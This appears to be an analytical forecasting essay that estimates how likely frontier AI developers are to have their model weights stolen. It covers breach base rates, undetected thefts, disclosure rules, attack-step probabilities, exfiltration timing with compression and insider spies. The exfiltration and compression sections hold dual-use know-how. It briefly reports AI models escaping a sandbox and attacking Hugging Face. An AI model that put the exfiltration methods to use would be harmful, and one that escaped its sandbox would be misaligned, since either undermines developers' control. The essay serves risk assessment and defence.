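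For a forecaster, these general rates are mainly useful as a check on the count of break-ins. A model that gave a large technology firm a 1% yearly chance of any serious incident would be hard to reconcile with them. The rates provide very little evidence about how often an intruder reaches a closely guarded asset.

### Blending a broad class with a narrow one

The priors used so far don't use any information about other companies. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that this makes Laplace's rule overestimate the chance of unprecedented events. Before any observations, the rule gives an event a 50% chance of happening in the first year, so it would have given every new developer an even chance of losing its weights within a year of starting. Nothing in the history of large technology firms supports a chance that high. The essay criticizes Jeffreys' prior for the same reason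 and recommends choosing the starting chance from reference classes. With a starting chance of 1%, twenty years without an event would lower the estimate only to about 0.8%.

Atwood's 1994 report offers a way to do this for rates. It keeps Jeffreys' α of 0.5 but chooses β so that the prior's mean equals m, the rate in a broad class with plenty of events. That requires β = 1/(2m). After n events in t developer-years of the narrow class, the posterior mean is:

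(n + 0.5)/(t + 1/(2m))

The prior is centred on the rate from the broad class but has the weight of only half an event, so data from the narrow class can still change the estimate. The table combines the 20 developer-years without a theft with each of three possible broad classes from the record of the eight large firms.

| Broad class | m, per 100 firm-years | 1/(2m), in firm-years | Blended mean for one developer | Chance that at least one of five is hit in a year |
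|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected assets, one confirmed loss | 0.7 | 68 | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Protected assets, four losses with the disputed cases | 2.9 | 17 | 1.4% | 6% |
| Code or email since 2020 | 17.9 | 2.8 | 2.2% | 9% |

The last row is best read as a ceiling, because a developer's weights should be at least as well protected as its code. The first row may be too low, because developers probably guard weights less tightly than a signing key. On public evidence alone, it is therefore easier to defend a yearly chance of about 3% to 9% that at least one of five developers has its weights stolen than a chance of 11% or 20%. Hidden thefts would raise the range.

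Blending also keeps a forecast from changing sharply after the first event. If one of the five developers confirmed a theft next year, the raw rate for developers would rise from zero to 4% (1 in 25 developer-years), while the blended mean in the first row would rise from 0.6% to 1.6%.

Google and Meta belong to both classes, but this double counting matters far less than the choice of broad class. Taking their 8 developer-years out of the broad class changes the first row only from 68 firm-years to 64.

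The more breach rates vary among the firms in a broad class, the more a developer's estimate should depend on its own history rather than the class's record. If the rates are nearly equal, a short history should barely change the estimate. The intrusions into code or email give a rough measure of this variation. Microsoft had seven, five other firms had one each, and Apple and SAP had none. The mean is 1.5 per firm and the variance is 5.1, far above the 1.5 expected if every firm had the same Poisson rate. A gamma prior that reproduces this spread has α of about 0.6 and β of about 7 firm-years, so the group's record carries as much weight as about seven years of the developer's own history.

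Under that prior, OpenAI's three break-ins by outsiders in four years give an estimated rate of 33 per 100 developer-years, well below the raw rate of 75. Anthropic, with no confirmed break-in to its own systems, gets about 6 instead of zero. These estimates are rough, partly because the rules for counting incidents at AI developers were looser. They also depend heavily on including Microsoft. The other seven firms' rates vary less than chance alone would produce, so without Microsoft the method would give every developer the same rate.

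Atwood's 2014 paper recommends borrowing from similar equipment in this way, and also suggests breaking a complex event into parts that have recorded failures. The second approach suits weight theft because the known break-ins at frontier developers give a usable but imprecise estimate of a × f, the yearly rate of successful entry. The prior then matters mainly for w, the chance that an intruder who gets in steals the weights.

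## Correcting for thefts that are not detected or not disclosed

Twenty developer-years without an announced weight theft are not the same as 20 developer-years without a theft. Before the public can learn of a theft, someone usually has to discover it and then make it known. On average:

public thefts = true thefts × chance of detection × chance of publication after detection

The last two factors multiply to give the disclosure probability. If a theft has a 60% chance of being detected, and a detected theft has a 50% chance of being made public, the disclosure probability is 30%, and an average of three in every ten thefts would enter the public record. Forecasters have to estimate both factors from other intrusions and from the reporting laws that would apply.

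### How long intruders go unnoticed

The best data on detection come from companies that investigate breaches. Mandiant, Google's security firm, spent more than 500,000 hours on such work in 2025. According to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median dwell time, from an intruder's entry to detection, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. That figure includes both extortion gangs and spies. The median was 122 days for espionage alone, and the same for North Korean IT workers, who get inside companies as staff. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program that gives attackers lasting access through network equipment, averaged 393 days.

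Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the investigations. Outsiders alerted them in 34%, and the attackers in the other 14%, often to demand a ransom. A spy who steals weights has no reason to announce it, and if we exclude the cases that attackers announced, outsiders gave the first warning in about 40% of the rest (34% ÷ 86%). Warnings from outsiders also came later, after a median of 25 days, compared with nine when the victim found the intruder, according to longform.social.

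Dwell times give a rough ceiling on the chance of detection. Suppose that intrusions begin evenly over a period T, that each has the same chance of detection every day, and that the average dwell time is m. By the end of the period, the share that someone has noticed is:

1 − (1 − exp(−T/m)) / (T/m)

Under these assumptions, a median of 122 days corresponds to an average of 176 days.

| Dwell time | Share noticed after one year | Share noticed after four years |
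|---|---|---|
| Espionage, median of 122 days | 58% | 88% |
| BRICKSTORM, average of 393 days | 35% | 74% |

The true shares are probably lower, because Mandiant can investigate only detected intrusions. If half of all spies were never detected and the other half had a median dwell time of 122 days, Mandiant would still report 122 days. Its clients are also not a random sample of companies. Even the direction of the trend is hard to interpret, because better detection can raise the median by exposing old intrusions that nobody would have found before.

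Frontier developers may watch their networks more closely than Mandiant's typical client does. However, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) also reported the doubts about both companies' defences against state-backed hackers, and those doubts are a reason not to assume that either company is much better at catching spies.

Finding an intruder is also easier than finding out what the intruder took. Many companies keep activity logs for only 90 days, so after a 393-day intrusion the records of the first 300 days or so are gone. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) adds that network equipment often has too little storage to preserve much evidence. Some attackers erase logs. Mandiant warns that victims without firm evidence may have to assume the worst and disclose a theft they cannot confirm. A developer in that position might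 announce that someone "may have" copied its weights, so a forecasting question should specify in advance how to treat such a statement.

The large size of model weights makes their theft more likely to be detected. If a state had stolen weights in the past four years, 60% is a defensible guess for the chance that someone would have detected it by now, but 30% would also be easy to defend.

### Whether a stolen model would give itself away

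An undetected theft could still come to light when the thief uses the model. The developer can put the same questions to the suspect model and its own copy, then look for the same phrasing and odd mistakes. If the thief sells access, any customer might also recognise the model. This is a strong reason to expect that a theft by a criminal group or a company that wants revenue would not stay secret.

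The argument is much weaker when the thief is a state. An intelligence service can run the model on a closed network, where the developer never sees its answers. It also has good reason to keep quiet, because a developer that learns of the theft will look for the way in and close it, which could stop the service from stealing the next model. The group that stole Microsoft's signing key showed similar restraint in choosing its targets.

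Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, makes it harder to infer theft from a resemblance between models. A model trained on Claude's answers can sound like Claude even if nobody has stolen Claude's weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cyber-defence agency CISA said that six China-based firms had run large-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A thief could also train a new model on the stolen model's outputs and release only the new one, which would look like ordinary distillation.

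The warning covered in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) shows that US agencies are willing to publicly accuse Chinese firms of taking AI capabilities. They might do the same after a weight theft. But if an agency learned of the theft by spying on the thief, an announcement could expose its source.

Using the stolen model therefore raises the chance of being caught a lot for a commercial thief, but only slightly for a state that keeps the model to itself. The difference narrows if the state shares the model widely, since each new user is another possible source of a leak.

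### What a developer must report

Three sets of rules could require a developer to report the loss of its weights, but only the US securities rules require it to tell the public.

| Rules | When a loss of weights is reportable | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | If it results in death or bodily injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 |
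| EU code of practice | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Five days after the developer becomes aware | Nothing, unless the developer chooses to publish |
| US securities rules | If a listed company judges it material | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), through a public filing | Four business days after that judgement | The nature, scope, timing and likely impact |

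#### California

The condition in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) excludes most of the thefts that a forecaster cares about, because weights copied to a foreign intelligence service's server, for example, have not injured anyone. The theft would become reportable if the thief later used the model to cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, one of several concessions to the bill's opponents.

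California's public records law does not apply to the reports. The state may pass them to the federal government, but its yearly summaries must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

The law also forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, so an explicit denial of a theft could be somewhat stronger evidence than silence. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer that had failed to notice a theft could still deny it.

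#### The European Union

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets a lower bar for reporting. Signatories must report a serious breach, such as "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", within five days, even if they only suspect with reasonable likelihood that their model was involved. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

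The duty applies when a model's "involvement" led to the breach. That wording clearly covers a model that copies itself out, but it is an awkward fit for a human thief copying files. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The code is also voluntary. Developers may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

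#### US securities rules

The securities rules require listed companies, including Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to disclose material incidents, but they don't apply to privately owned developers. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that companies must judge for themselves whether an incident is material. A very large company might decide that the theft of an older model is not. The government can also delay a filing, as it did for F5.

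Companies may voluntarily report incidents they have not judged material, according to the guide *Cybersecurity Incidents*. Between December 2023 and early 2025, 54 companies filed 80 reports of cyber incidents, only 26 of them under the mandatory provision, according to Compliance Hub's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules*. These are small numbers for a market with thousands of listed companies.

The duty to disclose may also weaken. In April 2026 five financial trade associations urged the SEC to repeal or narrow it (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). In *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), SIFMA asks for the same relief for foreign companies listed in the United States, which have a similar duty. The SEC planned to propose changes to its wider disclosure rules that autumn, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC’s Atkins Says No-Action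 Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions*.

#### Disclosure without a legal duty

Companies often disclose more than the law requires. California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report its models' attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, but OpenAI announced its role within days, after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. But a weight theft may have no outside victim to disclose it. An intruder broke into OpenAI's staff forum in early 2023, and the public learned of it from the press more than a year later.

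KQED also warned that other developers' silence about similar incidents did not mean that none had happened. In July, its list of companies that had said nothing about such incidents included Meta, where Axios later reported some.

We judge from this mixed record that the public has a 50% chance of learning about a detected theft. If a state's theft has a 60% chance of being detected, the chance that it becomes public is 30%, though anything from 10% to 50% is plausible. For a gang that publishes or sells what it steals, the chance could be above 80%.

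### The zero-theft estimate with hidden thefts

Let D be the disclosure probability. If thefts occur at a rate of h, they become public at a rate of D × h, and the chance of seeing none in T developer-years is exp(−D × h × T). The formulas for a count of zero therefore still work, with D × T in place of T.

At D = 30%, the 20 developer-years count as 6. The mean rate under Jeffreys' prior rises from 2.5% (0.5/20) to 8.3% (0.5/6) per developer per year, and the 95% upper bound rises from 9.6% to 32%. The chance that at least one of five developers has its weights stolen next year, whether or not the theft becomes public, rises from 11% to 26%.

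These results are very sensitive to D. The mean is 4.2% when D is 60% and 25% when D is 10%. As D approaches zero, the mean grows without limit, even with no additional evidence of theft. This happens because Jeffreys' prior gives some weight to very high rates, and a record that misses nearly every theft can't rule them out.

Blending in the record of the eight large technology firms moderates the estimate. But that record also omits thefts that were not detected or not disclosed, so a forecaster who corrects only the developers' record will get an estimate that is too low. The table gives the chance that at least one of five developers has its weights stolen in a year, with D set to 30% wherever a correction applies.

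| Broad class | No correction | Developers' record corrected | Both records corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected assets, one confirmed loss | 2.7% | 3.2% | 8% |
| Protected assets, four losses with the disputed cases | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| Code or email since 2020 | 9% | 20% | 24% |

For protected assets, the last column is the most reasonable, since the theft of Microsoft's key could easily have stayed secret. The same column probably overcorrects for code and email, because criminals made some of those thefts public themselves. The correction raises the estimate based on public evidence alone, 3% to 9%, to roughly 8% to 24%, and most of the increase comes from an assumed value of D.

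A single value of D also hides the effect of delay. Insurers call losses that have happened but have not yet reached them "incurred but not reported", and recent years contain the most. Suppose that 45% of thefts from the earliest of the four years would be public by now, then 40%, 25% and 10% for the later years. The average is still 30%, and five developers still have 6 effective developer-years. But the latest year, 2026, supplies only half a developer-year of that total, so a lack of publicly known thefts from 2026 is very weak evidence about the risk in that year.

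### What silence proves

Bayes' rule shows how far the lack of a public theft should change a forecaster's mind. Take someone who believed, before considering the silence, that there was a 30% chance that a theft had occurred. If 40% of thefts would have surfaced by now, 60% would have stayed hidden, and the updated probability is:

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.18 / 0.88 ≈ 20%

The 1 in the formula is the chance of silence if no theft occurred. Other starting beliefs give these results:

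| Chance that a theft would have surfaced | Starting from 10% | Starting from 30% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 28% | 57% |
| 40% | 6% | 20% | 47% |
| 80% | 2% | 8% | 23% |

A lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none has happened, unless most thefts would become public. Two people who put the probability of a theft at 10% and 60% before considering this evidence might lower their estimates only to 6% and 47%. They disagree about how capable attackers are and how well developers defend themselves.

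If any theft has occurred, the chance that at least one has become public can be 40% even when each theft has only a 30% chance of disclosure, because there may have been more than one. For example, the corrected prior based on one confirmed loss of a protected asset implies a 29% chance of at least one theft in 20 developer-years and, if there was any theft, a 42% chance that at least one is public by now. Given that no theft has become public, the chance that one has already happened is 19%.

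That 19% and the 8% yearly chance in the table come from the same prior and the same record, in which no theft has become public. A forecaster who lowered the 8% again for that reason would be counting the same evidence twice.

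## The steps between entering a network and copying the weights

A breach rate overstates the rate of weight theft because many intruders never reach a company's most closely guarded assets, and some never look for them. The frontier developers had 25 break-ins by outsiders per 100 developer-years. To get a theft rate, a forecaster must multiply that figure by w, the chance that an intruder with a foothold goes on to copy the weights.

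### A chain of conditional probabilities

Forecasters cannot measure w directly, so they split the path into steps. An intruder has to gain wider permissions, find the weights, reach the machines that hold them, and get a copy out before anyone intervenes. If S1, S2 and S3 stand for success at each step, the chance of completing all three is:

P(S1, S2 and S3) = P(S1) × P(S2 given S1) × P(S3 given S1 and S2)

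This rule is exact even when the steps are linked, provided that each probability applies only to intruders who completed every earlier step. With made-up probabilities of 40%, 50% and 50%, w is 10%, so 25 break-ins per 100 developer-years would lead to 2.5 thefts.

Splitting the path into steps helps because investigators have seen many intruders gain wider permissions or move between machines, though they have never documented the whole path to a frontier model's weights. However, small errors compound, so a forecaster who overestimates each of eight probabilities by a tenth of its value gets a product more than double the correct value (1.1^8 ≈ 2.1).

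### Step probabilities from a ransomware scenario

The most detailed public set of step probabilities comes from the research organisation SaferAI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, built to estimate how much AI helps attackers. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics", such as initial access and exfiltration.

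In the one baseline model published in full, a criminal group of about ten people, at RAND's OC3 tier, attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The group enters through a known flaw in an internet-facing system, steals data, then encrypts the company's files and demands a ransom. The baseline assumes that AI gives the attackers no meaningful help.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
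|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running the attacker's code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining higher permissions | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Mapping the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Moving to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gathering the data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeping control from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Exfiltration | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| **All eight multiplied** | **0.2%** | **8.0%** | **47%** |

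The low and high values are the 5th and 95th percentiles. Murray and colleagues give 6.4% for the whole attack because they also include an 80% chance that the encryption succeeds, a step that someone stealing weights does not need.

The range from 0.2% to 47% exaggerates the uncertainty, because either end requires all eight estimates to be wrong in the same direction. The 8% is also only a rough centre, because it is the product of the most likely values for each step, which is generally not the most likely value of the product. Murray and colleagues therefore used Monte Carlo simulation. They drew a random value from a distribution for each step, multiplied the values together, and repeated this thousands of times.

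#### Where the numbers come from

The researchers set the baseline values by their own judgement, drawing on industry statistics, government reports and past cases, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed the model. They found no direct data for many steps. For example, they set the chance of running malicious code at 50% after weighing how many small companies have monitoring software and how few have staff to act on its alerts.

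Nine experts, of the 43 the researchers approached, then estimated how AI would change the numbers. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again, following a modified Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing one another's. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the approach and notes that the nuclear industry uses expert judgement in the same way where historical data are scarce.

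The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probabilities of individual steps, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Some of their answers were also hard to explain. For example, one expert gave an AI-assisted estimate that was a third of the baseline.

The researchers also asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate the same values in the roles of five experts. Multiplying its central estimates for the steps up to and including exfiltration gives about 13% for attackers using the best AI of late 2025, and 17% for attackers whose AI could solve every task in the two hacking benchmarks that the study used. Attackers in late 2026 have better tools than attackers had in 2025, so the baseline of 8% is out of date even for small companies.

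#### Matching the chain to the breach count

The 8% includes initial access, which the breach rate already covers, so multiplying a count of footholds by 8% counts that step twice. Leaving out initial access raises the product to 13%, or to 27% if a foothold also means that the attacker can run code.

A forecast that starts from a count of deeper intrusions needs even fewer steps. Intruders who are already reading a firm's code or email have often completed something like the first four steps, and the probabilities of the other four multiply to 45%. In the record of the eight large technology firms, only 8% to 29% of such intrusions also reached a protected asset, depending on how the disputed cases are classified. Large firms probably guard those assets better than a small company guards its files, and some of the intruders never tried to reach them. If the forecast starts from a count of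 code thefts, the observed share is a better guide to w than the ransomware table.

Frontier developers also differ in their security commitments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have committed to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitments. Murray and colleagues modeled a closer case, in which a top-tier state operation steals designs from a large weapons contractor, but they relied on the AI model for that case's AI-assisted estimates. They advise against using any of their exact numbers to make decisions.

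### Where simple multiplication fails

#### Skill links the steps

Suppose that half of all intruders are experts who complete each of four steps 90% of the time, and the other half are novices who complete each one 10% of the time. The average success rate at every step is 50%, so a forecaster who multiplies averages gets 6%. The true figure is 33%:

0.5 × 0.9^4 + 0.5 × 0.1^4 ≈ 0.33

Most novices fail at the first step, so nearly everyone who reaches the fourth is an expert. The correct conditional probabilities of success at the four steps are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, so the chance of completing all four is 33%. Weak defences also make success at one step correlated with success at the next, because a company that misses the first sign of an intruder is more likely to miss the next.

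Murray and colleagues reduced this problem by asking their experts how likely each step was to succeed if the previous one had, and by modelling one tier of attacker at a time. But many of the statistics behind the baseline describe attackers and companies in general. In their companion paper, Murray and colleagues warn that simple methods of combining probabilities in safety arguments often rest on doubtful assumptions of independence.

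#### Attackers try again

An intruder who fails at a step can often try another way. If the group in the table had two independent tries at every step, the product of the step probabilities would rise from 8% to 47%. This increase is too large, because some of the table's estimates already allow for repeated tries.

Failures can also expose the intruder. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability s, and that each failure leads the defender to expel the intruder with probability d. If the intruder keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of success is:

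s / (s + d × (1 − s))

An intruder may keep retrying a step that works on only 10% of attempts. If each failure carries a 5% risk of expulsion, the intruder eventually succeeds 69% of the time. The chance falls to 36% if the risk is 20%, and to 10% if every failure ends the intrusion. Slow reactions by the defender can therefore matter as much as the difficulty of the step. A forecaster should count a detection only if someone acts on it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert about its models' behaviour.

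#### There is more than one route

The table follows a single route to the weights, but developers keep weights in several places, including research systems and the servers that handle customer requests, so an intruder may have more than one route. If three independent routes each have an 8% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 22% (1 − 0.92^3). Real routes share some defences, so extra routes usually raise the chance by less than this.

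The routes to the weights also differ between models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes stealing a model used only inside a company as "likely no easier (and possibly harder)" than stealing a public one. A forecast about unreleased models may therefore need a lower w.

Correlated steps, repeated tries and extra routes all raise the estimate, sometimes several-fold. A frontier developer's stronger defences lower it, as does the fact that many intruders aren't interested in weights. A w of around 10% is a reasonable starting point for intruders in general, but a persistent, skilled attacker who wants the weights could plausibly have a 50% chance of copying them.

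### Why the size of the weights matters

The 85% for exfiltration is the number in the table least suited to weight theft. It applies to a small company that rarely checks what leaves its network, and to a thief who takes ordinary business files. Lapsus$ published 9 gigabytes of files from Microsoft. A model with 1.8 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 3.6 terabytes, or 400 times as much. A thief who could copy the Microsoft files in six hours would need 100 days to copy the model at the same rate.

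The size of the weights does not by itself prevent theft, as Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data from Nvidia. A large size helps the defender when outgoing traffic is limited or watched. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists two advantages for defenders, the size of the weights and the predictability of a model server's behavior. The attacker's main advantage is that customers legitimately make huge numbers of requests to the same servers, so there is plenty of traffic in which to hide stolen data.

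#### The exfiltration time model

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, modelled an attacker who already controls a server with readable weights but must send them out slowly, hidden in normal traffic. If the defender has the same chance p of detecting the theft each day, and the transfer takes T days, the attacker succeeds with probability:

(1 − p)^T

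At p = 1%, a transfer of 100 days succeeds 37% of the time, and one of five days succeeds 95% of the time. The time depends on three quantities:

T = M × c / B

M is the size of the model, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, and B is the amount of data the attacker can hide in a day's traffic. The table uses the paper's assumptions for a 3.6-terabyte model. These assumptions are generous to the attacker, who controls 200,000 customer accounts and can use a tenth of the data sent to those accounts.

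| What the service sends to customers | Compression | Days needed | Success at p = 0.1% | Success at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | None | 6,000 | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| Text | 32-fold | 188 | 83% | 15% |
| Text and images | None | 118 | 89% | 31% |
| Text and images | 32-fold | 3.7 | 99.6% | 96% |

Adding images shortens the transfer even more than compression does, because images give the attacker about 50 times as much traffic to hide in. A strict limit on how much data can leave the servers would lengthen it. Brown and colleagues call such limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences.

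#### What daily chance of detection is realistic

Brown and colleagues use a 0.1% daily chance of detection, which implies that an intruder would go unnoticed for an average of 1,000 days. Mandiant's dwell times suggest a higher chance, about 0.6% a day for espionage in general and 0.25% for BRICKSTORM cases. At 0.6% a day, a transfer that takes 100 days would succeed 55% of the time.

These values may be too high, because Mandiant sees only detected intrusions, or much too low for an intruder who is moving terabytes.

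The model also assumes that sending data faster does not make detection more likely, a limitation that the researchers acknowledge. If the daily chance of detection instead rises in proportion to the amount sent, with k the risk per unit of data and V the total sent, then:

(1 − kV/T)^T ≈ exp(−kV)

The time T drops out, so the attacker gains nothing by copying the weights slowly or quickly. Compression still helps, because it reduces V. If a full copy has a 37% chance of getting out, a copy one-twentieth of the size has a 95% chance, the same improvement as before.

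#### How far weights can shrink

Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training. Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models from the Qwen2 family, which they scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression from 16 bits | Score after repair | Original score |
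|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% | 56.5% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% | 56.5% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% | 56.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% | 70.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% | 70.5% |

The smaller model lost very little at 14-fold compression, which the researchers round up to 16-fold. The repair used a billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of the model's original training data. The larger model did much worse, but they gave it only a twentieth as much text for the repair, so the results do not show whether larger models are harder to compress.

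The paper's abstract mentions compression of up to 100-fold, and its main text suggests that 160-fold may be possible for a model with 70 billion parameters. That estimate is based on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, not on full tests of what the model could still do. The time model uses 32-fold compression, slightly above the level at which the smallest model lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

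For a frontier model, the reduction in size could be even smaller. Developers often run models at two-fold or four-fold compression already, so a thief who could compress the original 16-fold would shrink the files on the server only four-fold to eight-fold. Nobody has published a test on a model close to 1.8 trillion parameters. A forecaster can reasonably assume a reduction of four-fold to 16-fold, but 100-fold is still speculative.

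The same researchers tested a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy originated. The mark survived ordinary further training, but they did not test it against attempts to remove it. Such a mark would not lower w, but it could raise the disclosure probability if the thief let others obtain the stolen weights.

### Insiders as a separate route

An employee with access to the weights can skip most of these steps. The time model does not apply to someone who can copy the files onto a physical device, because copying 3.6 terabytes at one gigabyte per second takes about an hour. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks insiders among the most significant risks for weight theft and says that the background checks most technology companies use are insufficient.

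The best-known estimate of how many insiders work for a rival is in Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, in which China steals an American developer's weights. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the leading US company's staff with access to its most valuable secrets are compromised, meaning that they actively leak to the other side as spies or under coercion. The assumed share peaks at 1% in 2026. The table gives the chance that a group contains at least one compromised member, calculated as in Nevo's example of 50 employees.

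| People with access | Share of 0.5% | Share of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 18% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 99% | Almost 100% |

Dean also assumes that around 1,000 employees at a leading company could work with model weights in late 2024. At 0.5%, about five of them would be compromised. If that is right, either most compromised employees do not take weights, or thefts have stayed hidden. Employees who leak may well prefer research secrets because they are far easier to carry. Dean compares a kilobyte of secrets with two terabytes of weights a month and puts the difference at about a million times, but it is actually two billion.

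#### How good the espionage base rate is

Dean justifies the 0.5% by comparison with spies among the "top 1000" people in the Manhattan Project, which implies five spies. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the project designed the first atomic bombs, names four: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Dean's number is about right if all four belonged to the top 1,000, but Greenglass was a machinist, so he probably didn't. The whole project employed more than 100,000 people, and four spies among 100,000 is 0.004%, less than a hundredth of Dean's figure.

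The number of known spies is also a minimum, and it has grown over time. Historians made Seborer's story public only in 2019. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, the FBI learned of Hall's spying in the early 1950s, but the government never charged him because a trial would have exposed its ability to read Soviet messages. The government released those messages in the mid-1990s. A base rate calculated in 1960 from public cases would have missed two of the four spies.

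A much broader class, Americans with access to secrets, gives a much lower rate. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers people who committed espionage-related offences against the United States. NOIR4USA, a website about espionage, gives their number as 209, or about three a year. Suppose, for illustration, that three million Americans had access to secrets in a typical year and that each spy stayed active for ten years. Then about 0.001% of those with access would be active spies at any time, and a group of 200 would have only a 0.2% chance of containing at least one.

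A frontier developer probably lies between these extremes. Its secrets attract far more attention than those of a typical government office, and its staff have usually undergone less vetting. But the Manhattan Project included committed communists, such as Hall and Fuchs, who volunteered to help Soviet intelligence, and a foreign government may find fewer such sympathisers at an AI company today.

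Some insiders volunteer, which is a reason to doubt that doubling a state's recruiting budget would double the number of compromised employees. According to Heuer, of a US Defense Department security research centre, about 75% of the Americans with security clearances arrested for espionage over a 20-year period had volunteered or joined through a close friend. The true share may be lower, because professional recruiters may be better at keeping their agents hidden.

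#### From compromised employees to a yearly rate

The 63% is the chance that a compromised person is present, not the yearly chance of a theft. A forecaster also needs to know how long such people stay and what share of them copy the weights. Suppose a developer has one compromised person among 200, such people stay for four years on average, and one in five copies the weights during that time. The insider hazard rate is then 0.05 a year (1 × 0.2 / 4).

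For comparison, 25 outside break-ins per 100 developer-years and a w of 10% give 0.025 thefts per developer-year. Adding the insider rate of 0.05 brings the total to 0.075, or about a 7% chance of theft in a year. If the compromised share were 0.001% instead of 0.5%, the insider rate would fall to 0.0001, and nearly all the risk would come from outside. Without a better base rate for espionage at AI companies, forecasters can't be confident which route is more dangerous.

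## Estimating the probability for a given attacker

The rates so far are averages over every kind of attacker. A criminal group and an intelligence service would differ in how often they try to steal a developer's weights and how often they succeed, so a forecast for a particular attacker needs its own estimates of both. Three cases cover most of the range of attackers: a major criminal group (OC3 in RAND's tiers), a state's routine operations (OC4) and a state's top-priority operation (OC5).

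### What each tier can do

RAND (2024) assessed 38 methods of attack in nine categories, including exploiting software flaws, tampering with suppliers, entering buildings and recruiting staff. The experts' scores reflect both whether an attacker could carry out a method and whether it would accept the cost and risk.

Eight methods scored 1, the lowest score, for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. A criminal group therefore has at most 30 methods with a realistic chance of success. RAND built each security level around the methods that scored above 1 for the matching attackers, so a developer can meet SL3 in full without the measures that would stop the eight methods.

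The experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower tiers. They differed most over large stockpiles of unknown software flaws and over side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions.

RAND gives reasons to suspect its scores are too low for states. Most advanced groups stay hidden for years, so public cases understate their abilities. States also reuse their tools. A browser flaw might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but an agency that already has one pays far less to use it again.

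Because the scores assume a company at SL1, they are closer to a ceiling for a better-defended developer.

### How well developers are defended

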